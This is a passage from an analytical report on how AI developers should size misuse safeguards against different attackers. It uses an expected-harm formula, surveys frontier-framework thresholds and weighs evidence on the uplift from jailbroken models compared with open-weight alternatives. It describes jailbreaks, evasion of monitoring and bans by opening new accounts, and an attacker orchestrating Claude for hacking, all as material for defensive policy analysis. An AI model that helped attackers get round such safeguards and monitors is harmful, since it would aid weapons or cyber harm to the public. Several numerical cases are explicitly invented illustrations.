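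A related argument is that attackers choose the easiest route, which is seldom a clever jailbreak. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, calls jailbreaking a researchers' playground and says that criminals prefer open-weight models with the safeguards removed. He also wrote that a successful jailbreak revealed little that people couldn't find through search engines and in textbooks. Zhang and colleagues' trial makes that harder to believe, because people with a web browser did much worse than people with a model.

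Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that most possible attacks never happen because they would be unprofitable. This is their explanation for why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many are careless about security. Criminals attack people in bulk, they argue, so an attack has to make money on average. If trying one target costs *c*, the attack succeeds against a share *p* of targets, and each success brings in *G*, the attack is profitable only when *pG* is greater than *c*.

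If a scam costs $2 per target and one person in a thousand loses $500 to it, the average gain is 50 cents per target, so a sensible criminal won't run it. The one person who would fall for it is safe because the criminal would have to pay to try the other 999 as well. By the same reasoning, a safeguard can stop people who want money by making the attack cost more than it brings in, even if the safeguard can be broken.

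AI can also make attacks cheaper. If a model cuts the cost of the scam to 20 cents per target, the scam becomes profitable even though the victims are no more careless than before. Anthropic sees this in hacking, where AI lowers the skill and labour needed for an attack but leaves the rewards much the same. The economic argument doesn't apply to every attacker. Spies can spend more on a target than its secrets would sell for, and terrorists aren't trying to make a profit.

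Klempner thinks effort discourages violent extremists too. He says roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out each time the effort a plot requires doubles. If so, a safeguard that raises the work from one evening to sixteen would leave about one attacker in sixteen. He presents this as a general pattern and doesn't test it in the exercise.

Even if Klempner is right about how many people give up, that doesn't settle whether people who make little effort do most of the harm. Suppose attackers are sorted into bands by the most effort they are willing to make, with each band covering twice the effort of the one below. By his rule, each band contains half as many people as the one below. If harm per person less than doubles from one band to the next, the low-effort bands do most of the damage, but if it more than doubles, the few most persistent attackers do.

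### The misuse that nobody catches

Threat reports can't settle who misuses models, because companies see only the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, all of which a careful attacker tries to avoid. Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, since better attackers make their work look legitimate. Some people may not know that they are part of an attack. Most researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so they could have described their work honestly to a model.

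If a developer catches some kinds of attackers more often than others, its ban records can badly misrepresent who misuses its model. For example, if 900 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the developer catches 60% of the novices and 10% of the experts, it bans 540 novices and 10 experts. Experts are then 10% of the attackers but less than 2% of those banned.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and this can distort the picture the other way. Anthropic says it selected its "most notable and novel" cases and that they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues used only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Someone who asks once for a fraudulent letter and leaves is unlikely to appear in either set of cases. These reports show that certain kinds of attacker exist, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is.

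A lack of observed misuse is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the period its 2026 report covers. The safeguards may have driven attackers away. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up and turned to models they thought had weaker protection. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if skilled attackers had got past the safeguards undetected.

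A developer could estimate how many attackers it misses by having red-teamers pose as attackers without telling its monitoring staff. If the staff catch one in ten of these testers and have banned ten real expert attackers, the developer would infer that there are about a hundred in all. The estimate works only if the testers behave like real attackers, which the developer can't easily check for attackers it has never seen.

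Even perfect monitoring would find few cases of the rarest harms. Suppose that four years pass without anyone using a model to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. If such attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). At one attack every ten years, this chance is 67%, so four years without an attack would be no surprise. Even at three attacks every four years, the chance is still 5%.

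Older history may not help much either, because models could remove the obstacles that made earlier attackers fail. Klempner cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and plenty of motivation but often failed, which he blames on its lack of the practical knowledge that written protocols leave out. He thinks such a group might now be able to use a leading model to find out why its experiment had failed.

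## Matching the attacker to the severity of the harm

A developer that can't count its attackers still has to choose which of them its safeguards must stop. The usual principle is that safeguards should stop stronger attackers when the potential harm is worse. A safeguard that stops only casual users may be enough for scam letters, but few people would accept it for biological weapons. A simple calculation shows why, and how much the principle depends on guesswork.

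### Adding up the expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm a developer would see if it could live through the same year many times. To estimate it for one kind of misuse, the developer multiplies four numbers for each attacker level and adds up the results:

> expected harm = Σ (*N* × *b* × *u* × *H*)

*N* is the number of people at that level who try to misuse the model in a year, and *b* is the chance that any one of them gets past the safeguards. Safeguards work mainly by lowering *b*. Marginal uplift, *u*, is how much the model raises the chance of success for a person who gets past the safeguards. If a scammer would succeed 30 times in 100 without the model and 40 times with it, *u* is 0.10. *H* is the harm from one success.

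Suppose Heron's maker applies the formula to fraud and to a weapon that would kill 100,000 people. Every number in these two cases is invented.

| Invented case | Attackers | *N* | *b* | *u* | *H* | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Casual users | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | $1,000 | **$20,000** |
| Fraud | Experts | 20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $1,000 | **$4,800** |
| Mass-casualty weapon | Casual users | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 100,000 deaths | **20 deaths** |
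| Mass-casualty weapon | Experts | 10 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 100,000 deaths | **800 deaths** |

The 800 deaths are an average. On these numbers, there is about a 0.8% chance that the model enables an expert to carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people.

Suppose Heron's maker can make only one improvement, which would halve *b* for one group of its choice. Against fraud, halving the casual users' chance saves $10,000 a year, while halving the experts' chance saves $2,400. Against the weapon, halving the casual users' chance saves 10 lives, while halving the experts' chance saves 400. Stopping every casual user would save only 20 lives, the same number as cutting the experts' chance from 80% to 78%.

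Experts matter more than casual users in the weapon case mainly because of *u*. The model helps an expert weapon-maker a hundred times as much as a casual one, but it helps an expert fraudster only three times as much. If it helped both groups of would-be weapon-makers equally, casual users would be the greater danger there too. The size of the harm doesn't explain the difference, because *H* is the same for both groups within each case and cancels out when we compare them.

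Severity matters once safeguards cost money. Suppose halving the experts' chance of success requires a stricter classifier, which costs honest users $50,000 a year in refused work. That is far too much to pay to prevent $2,400 of fraud, but in the weapon case it comes to $125 per expected death prevented, which almost anyone would pay. Worse harms therefore justify stopping attackers who are rarer or more expensive to stop, which is the best argument for the principle.

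### Guesses that nobody can check

The weapon case depends heavily on the experts' uplift, which the example puts at 1 in 1,000. If the uplift were 1 in 40,000, experts and casual users would each cause 20 expected deaths, and at any lower value, casual users would cause more. No experiment could distinguish these two values, because researchers would have to watch thousands of experts try to build the weapon.

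The weakest assumption in the fraud case is the number of experts. If there were 84 instead of 20, they would do more damage than all the casual users combined. A developer that catches one expert in ten would ban about two of 20 experts, or about eight of 84, so a difference of about six bans could change its view of which group does more damage.

Experts can also increase how much fraud casual users commit. If an expert published a simple jailbreak and the casual users' chance of success rose from 2% to 80%, fraud by casual users would rise from $20,000 to $800,000. A developer that counts only the $4,800 of fraud the experts commit themselves would miss this increase.

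Partly because of such problems, few companies base their safety rules on direct estimates of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, risk thresholds are the most direct measure but are hard to use reliably, so most companies rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do.

The formula can still show which guess matters. If Heron's maker asks ten specialists to estimate the experts' uplift and all ten answer above 1 in 40,000, their disagreement doesn't change the order of priorities. If half of them answer below that, the company doesn't know which attackers to worry about most, and it would be safer to plan for both groups.

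### The attackers that companies name

Most leading developers have published a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing the most severe risks from their models. Each framework sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The threshold may describe the attackers the model would help, and the safeguard requirement may describe the attackers the safeguards must stop, but these two groups can differ.

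Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 in Anthropic's risk documents), which concerns models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Anthropic thinks a developer whose model reaches this threshold should make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", so one harmful answer obtained by luck wouldn't count as a failure. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, lists the threshold as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview.

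Anthropic cares about such people because of their number. In an earlier version of the policy, it wrote that this capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do such damage. A more capable model can make weak attackers worth worrying about even when the harm and the safeguards stay the same. In the invented weapon case, casual users hardly matter when their uplift is 1 in 100,000, but if a better model raised it to 1 in 2,500, they would cause 800 expected deaths, as many as the experts.

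The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. At this threshold, safeguards should be strong enough that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". Anthropic thus follows the principle that a worse weapon calls for safeguards against a stronger attacker.

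However, these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has separate plans for itself. For CB-1, it expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. A company could fulfill this CB-2 plan with safeguards that a well-resourced team would defeat.

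Anthropic mentions states only in its threshold for automated research, which covers models that could replace its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. For these models, it recommends that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a regulatory filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and not by current ones.

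The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic has cyber safeguards, including the Fable 5 classifiers, but the table doesn't show which hackers those classifiers must stop.

The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describe the model rather than its user. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given "only a high level desired goal". The user of a Critical model needs hardly any domain skill, so almost everyone who gets past the safeguards becomes dangerous. *b* therefore matters more than who the attacker is.

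OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the higher threshold, Critical, and needed stronger safeguards. It is harder to establish how strong those safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that version, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it treats the level of assurance, and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The definitions may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

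The Frontier Model Forum has collected the cyber thresholds that six companies, not including xAI, had in place in January 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That is close to the formula above, but it doesn't specify whose attacks to add up. Meta describes outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company or widespread damage from scams. Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker's skill.

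| Capability threshold | Attacker named | Robustness required |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, CB-1:** known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Individuals and small teams can't reliably jailbreak the model. Anthropic expects to meet this. |
| **Anthropic, CB-2:** new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | A well-resourced team | Well-resourced teams are unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Industry recommendation only. |
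| **Anthropic, automated research** | *Silent* | No user gains significantly, even with a top-tier state's backing. Industry recommendation only. |
| **OpenAI, cyber High and Critical** | *Silent* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. |
| **Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1** | *Silent* | *Threshold is silent* |
| **Meta, cyber 1 to 3** | *Silent*, though one outcome specifies a well-protected target | *Threshold is silent* |
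| **Amazon, cyber** | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | *Threshold is silent* |
| **Microsoft, cyber High** | A person of low to medium skill | *Threshold is silent* |
| **Microsoft, cyber Critical** | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert attacking hardened targets | *Threshold is silent* |

Only Anthropic's rows specify which attacker the safeguards must stop. Amazon and Microsoft specify whom the model would help, but a safeguard built to stop only that person may be too weak. For example, a hacker with undergraduate knowledge might hire a skilled jailbreaker, and it's unclear from Amazon's threshold whether the safeguards must stop the two working together.

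### Whether the strongest attackers need a model

Trained weapons scientists may gain almost nothing from a model, because they already know most of what it could tell them. If *u* is close to zero for them, denying them access saves hardly anyone, however terrible the weapon is. On this view, developers should concentrate on people who are skilled enough to use the model's help but not to do without it.

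This argument works well for many attackers, but a small relative gain can still matter. Suppose a state's team has a 50% chance of building the weapon on its own and a 50.1% chance with Heron. That difference of 0.001 is the same uplift that each expert got in the invented case. If the team is certain to get past the safeguards, the uplift adds 100 expected deaths. But a state might build the weapon and never use it. If the chance of use is one in a hundred, the uplift adds only one expected death. For states, then, a developer has to estimate intentions as well as abilities, and intentions may matter more.

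A team can also have plenty of money and full-time jailbreakers but nobody who can design a new pathogen. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes this kind of team. There may be only hundreds of suitable specialists in the world, and most would presumably refuse to help, so a model that could replace one would be very valuable to the team.

Saving labour gives strong attackers another reason to use models in hacking. The suspected state-sponsored group GTG-1002 could presumably have hired more hackers, but it built software that let Claude do much of the work. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors was "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning the ability to organise a model's work into a larger operation. A group that is already skilled could use a model this way to attack more targets at once. This would increase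 the number of attempts per attacker in the formula, even if the chance of success at any one target stayed the same.

### Leaving states out

Companies often leave the strongest attackers out of their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, though Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum suggests that such groups "may receive less immediate value from these tools" and may pay more attention to international norms, but adds that they could still do great harm. It leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one capable group. The invented cases make that comparison using made-up numbers.

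Anthropic has changed its wording on this point several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons, according to the policy's changelog. A later version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the May 2026 version replaced this with a test of whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls this last change a clarification. A state programme could still count as a well-resourced team, but the threshold no longer mentions states.

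In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard for CB-1-type risks need not cover sophisticated insiders or employees working for a government. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the total harm. This is expected-harm reasoning in which the number of attackers is the deciding factor. It works well where many amateurs cause most of the harm, but it would fail in the invented weapon case, where ten people account for nearly all the expected deaths.

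Some evidence also suggests that states are interested. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's 2026 misuse report before its release, called its findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. This is one reviewer's reading, and attempts to use a model don't show that it helped much, but it makes it harder to assume that states won't use these models.

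Leaving states out of a claim has the same effect as setting their *N* to zero. A developer may have a good reason to do this, since it might be unable to stop a government without burdening its honest users more than they would accept. But states could still cause the harm, so the developer should say that it has left them out. The exclusion is also hard to apply after an attack, because the developer may be unable to tell who was behind it. If Heron's maker claims to stop every private group and then suffers an attack of unknown origin, it could blame a state.

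In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set a goal for internal red-teaming that could eventually help it withstand large, government-funded teams working only on jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026. But the goal only required the company to match or outperform the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. A state could employ more people for longer and would have no reason to report what they found.

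### The cost to honest researchers

Safeguards built to stop malicious experts are likely to hinder legitimate experts too. A casual user's questions about a dangerous virus may be quite different from a vaccine researcher's, but a trained biologist with bad intentions might ask almost the same questions as the researcher. The same problem arises with cyber safeguards.

The calculation should also include the harm a safeguard does by slowing legitimate research. In the invented weapon case, the stricter classifier saves 400 expected lives. If it also slowed vaccine research enough to cause 500 deaths, the company would do more good by leaving it out. Nobody can measure the number of deaths from slower research either. A developer that counts only the harm it prevents will always find a reason for stricter safeguards. Developers may be tempted to make this mistake because refused researchers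 are harder to count than refused requests.

Verified access can reduce the disruption to legitimate research. Anthropic's plan for CB-1 allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, so a vaccine laboratory can keep working while strangers face all the safeguards. But an attacker might get an exemption too. Suppose the stricter classifier has cut each expert's chance of success from 80% to 40%, and one of the ten experts then passes the identity check and faces no classifier. His chance rises to 100%, which adds 60 expected deaths. The stricter classifier still prevents 340 of the 400 expected deaths it would have prevented without exemptions, and honest biologists can work. If seven of the ten experts passed the check, however, expected deaths would be higher than before the company introduced the stricter classifier.

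### Where bans and identity checks can do the work

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, argue that developers can prevent some of the worst misuse without perfectly robust models, largely through monitoring, bans and identity checks. Greenblatt thinks that doing an enormous amount of damage through hacking or propaganda would probably take a huge number of requests, so people would be likely to notice the campaign before the damage became extreme. Governments and companies could then restrict access to the most powerful models.

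Monitoring and bans can stop an attacker who needs many harmful answers, even if the model has no resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose every jailbroken request gets a harmful answer, but monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each request, and the developer permanently bans the user after the first detection. The chance of completing *k* requests without a ban is then 0.95ᵏ, which is 60% for ten requests but only 0.6% for a hundred.

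The ban has to be permanent in practice, so identity checks matter. If the attacker can open a new account whenever he loses one, he loses about five accounts over a hundred requests and gets all his answers. The hacktivist who worked for a month on stolen keys and the developer who returned within days of a ban both got around account-level controls. The calculation also depends on each request having a separate chance of being caught. A disguise that gets past the monitoring once may get past it every time.

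The approach is weaker against harms that need only a few answers. If one long answer contains the missing step for a weapon, banning the user the next morning is too late. Greenblatt accepts that biological weapons are a harder case, but he isn't convinced that AI help would make a catastrophic attack much more likely. He thinks that laboratory work and the shortage of competent people who want to kill on that scale may remain obstacles, though he acknowledges that people who know more about the subject disagree. He also suggests that developers could remove biology from a model's training data, which would avoid the need for a perfect classifier. Honest biologists would then lose the model's help with biology unless they had a separate model.

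The attacker that a safeguard must resist depends on the form of the harm as well as its size. If a hacking campaign takes thousands of requests, a developer might accept that experts can jailbreak the model and rely on catching them. If building a weapon takes only ten requests, the developer would need safeguards that hold on an expert's first attempt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying similarly on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. Much of that document is about containing the company's own models, but the reasoning also applies to misuse.

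None of these measures stops people who have permission to do harm. Shlegeris separates weak attackers who gain dangerous abilities from powerful people who use AI to gain more power, such as a company's chief executive or a government that takes control of a model. These powerful people would not need a jailbreak or a false identity. Anthropic's recommendations for automated research address part of this problem by calling for internal controls that bind even the chief executive.

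Access controls also fail when a company doesn't apply them to everyone. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting them, but Anthropic's risk report says many lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

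## Allowing for what attackers can get elsewhere

In the expected-harm formula, *u* is the difference a model makes to an attacker's chance of success. Its size depends on what the attacker would have used instead, which could be a search engine or another company's model. The attacker will presumably pick whatever works best, so that is what the developer should compare its model with:

> marginal uplift = chance of success with the jailbroken model − chance of success with the best alternative

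Suppose an amateur hacker has a 5% chance of breaking into a small company's network with a search engine and free hacking tools, a 25% chance with an open-weight model, and a 30% chance with a jailbroken Heron. Heron's uplift is 25 percentage points over the search engine and free tools but only 5 points over the open-weight model. If the amateur can get the open-weight model and run it, 5 points is the right figure for judging Heron's safeguards, because stopping him from using Heron would only lower his chance from 30% to 25%.

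### Where the comparison comes from

This approach became prominent in the debate over whether companies should publish their models' parameters. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the "marginal risk" of open-weight models as the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, if an open-weight model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, the model's accuracy doesn't show that it has made anyone more dangerous.

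Their framework has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk that society already faces and the existing defences against it. The analyst then gives evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. The framework includes defences because they can cancel an improvement in the attack. For example, an email filter that catches phishing messages may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them.

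Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those studies hadn't shown an increase in risk, but not that they were wrong. When they applied the framework themselves, they found that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since hackers had used other tools for this for years. But the models added considerable risk in sexual images made without consent, because people with little skill could now produce images of a specific person.

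The finding about software flaws dates from early 2024, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then. Any measurement of uplift can go out of date, because both the model and its alternatives change.

### What belongs in the baseline

Search engines and textbooks belong in every baseline because almost anyone can use them. But the trial by Zhang and colleagues showed that they are a weak baseline, so a developer that compares its model only with the web may report a large uplift that attackers could also get from many other models.

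Specialist tools matter more to people with training. Hackers have programs that search for flaws automatically, and biologists have software for designing proteins. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) describes how researchers led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz used open-source design models to produce altered versions of known toxins that could evade the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers withheld their finding until the makers of the screening software had fixes. Someone with the skill to use such tools doesn't need a jailbroken chatbot for the same step, but few amateurs have that skill.

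Open-weight models are probably the most important alternative, since users can remove the safeguards and no company can ban users from running them. Some have few working safeguards to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 helped the testers develop software attacks without refusing, but it was much less capable than the leading American models.

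Closed models from other companies also count as something attackers can get elsewhere if their safeguards are weaker. Attackers switch between companies. For example, the platform that gave virologists access to Claude used a competitor's model for any request that Claude would refuse.

An alternative belongs in the baseline only if the attacker the claim covers would find it and manage to use it. The office worker who gives up after three refusals won't install an open-weight model, so his baseline is a search engine. A persistent amateur might well install one. Determined experts can combine several models with specialist tools, so the fair comparison for them is between all their resources with Heron and the same resources without it.

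### How far open-weight models lag

If open-weight models were as good as the best closed ones, jailbreaking a closed model would gain an attacker almost nothing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January. Epoch compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months.

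The true gap may be larger. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also warns that closed developers don't always release their best models, but that matters less here because outside attackers can't jailbreak unreleased models.

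A general index can also hide differences between fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up. AISI also found that safeguards hardly slowed its testers.

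Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newer GLM-5.3 a lag towards the top of AISI's range. The lag could grow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American controls on renting chips and stronger measures against distillation (training one model on another's output).

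A model's lag in months doesn't convert directly into uplift. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier in December. Yet Tom's Hardware gives its score on one popular index as 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Both figures can be right if the leading models improved a great deal in those three months. Uplift depends on what the better model can do that the other can't, and a jump at the frontier can suddenly make that difference large. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also says that its figures provide no information about other abilities, so a developer can't use them to argue that a jailbreak in biology adds little.

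### A trial in a real laboratory

For biology, the best evidence on novices comes from an experiment with real cells and equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring what a novice could do after a successful jailbreak.

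Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By the definition above, that is an uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes, chance could easily have produced the difference. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%.

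The trial therefore doesn't show that AI is useless to novices. Its result is compatible with AI more than doubling their success or cutting it by three quarters, but it counts against a very large effect, such as the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

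Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance). When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches laboratory technique better than reading about it.

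These numbers are hard to apply to a robustness claim today for two reasons. First, the models are from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Second, the comparison group had no AI, whereas an attacker can now download an open-weight model. The trial measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, so even a repeat with current models wouldn't show how much a jailbroken Heron helps people who already have an open-weight model. Measuring that would require a third group with access to the best open-weight model and no better model.

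### Answers that get worse after a jailbreak

A jailbreak can also damage the answers it unlocks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, and few people are qualified to do it, so they used questions with known answers instead, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse these questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model:

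> jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered count towards the second figure, so refusals don't affect the tax.

The worst jailbreak reduced accuracy on mathematics by 92%. One of Meta's Llama 3.1 models normally got 94% of the school problems right, and a jailbreak that reduced its accuracy by 91% left it with about 8%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on Anthropic's own safety training to produce refusals and reworded the problems to sound harmful. Some jailbreaks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. To check that the strange wording didn't cause the fall, they used accuracy on problems about unicorns and magic potions as the baseline.

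Other jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of the model's answers. The size of this reduction, called the jailbreak tax, had no clear connection with how often a jailbreak worked, and it was no smaller in larger Llama models. A jailbreak can therefore have a high success rate and still produce useless answers, so developers should grade the model's answers as well as count refusals, as Clymer and colleagues' safety case does.

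The tax can determine whether a jailbreak gives any uplift. Suppose Heron would answer 90% of an attacker's questions correctly without safeguards, and the best open-weight model would answer 70% correctly. A jailbreak with a 26% tax reduces Heron's accuracy to about 67%, so the attacker would do better with the open-weight model. The same is true for any tax above about 22%.

A developer shouldn't count on this for protection, though. An amateur who copies the first jailbreak he finds may get much worse answers without noticing, but an expert can compare several jailbreaks and keep the one that degrades the answers least. The experiment also used models from 2024 and tested them on arithmetic, which is a rough substitute for months of planning. The exercise that Klempner described produced some usable answers from leading models in 2026, but it didn't compare them with the same models' answers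 without safeguards, so it can't show how large the jailbreak tax was.

### Who gains most

Marginal uplift also depends on the attacker's domain skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes and ask precise questions, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For one task in their trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it. The trial had no trained scientists for comparison, so it can't confirm this explanation.

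Denmark's biosecurity centre takes a similar view in its national assessment of biological threats, published in June 2026. According to Sørensen, the centre concludes that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background but significant help to competent people, above all in developing new weapons. It reasons that chatbots make things up, so someone who already knows the subject has to check their answers. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and the two chatbot studies that Sørensen says the assessment cites date from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved since then, which should help novices in particular, because they can't correct the errors themselves.

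Sørensen thinks developers concentrate on novices because novices are easy to test. A company can recruit people with no training and see whether a model gets them further than a search engine does. Recruiting experienced virologists for months is much harder. The Danish centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Presumably almost none of them want to hurt anyone, but least is known about how much a model would help them.

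Professionals may gain speed, which a single probability of success can miss. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of completing a weapon within three years, with or without Heron, so the uplift over three years is zero. If the team's chance of finishing within six months is 20% without Heron and 50% with it, the uplift over six months is 30 points, and the authorities have much less time to find the team. An uplift figure should therefore come with a period of time, as in Clymer and colleagues' curves of success against time spent.

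### When every developer measures against the others

The baseline includes other developers' models, so it rises whenever one of them releases a better or less protected model. Every release can therefore look harmless while the danger grows. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the amateur hacker's chance of success 2 percentage points above the best alternative at the time. Every developer can truthfully report an uplift of 2 points, but after the tenth release the amateur's chance has risen by 20 points.

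Developers can also use each other's weak safeguards to excuse their own. If Heron and a rival's model are equally easy to jailbreak and each raises the amateur's chance of success from 5% to 25%, neither provides any uplift over the other. The amateur could use whichever model remained unfixed, so the chance would return to 5% only if both developers fixed their safeguards.

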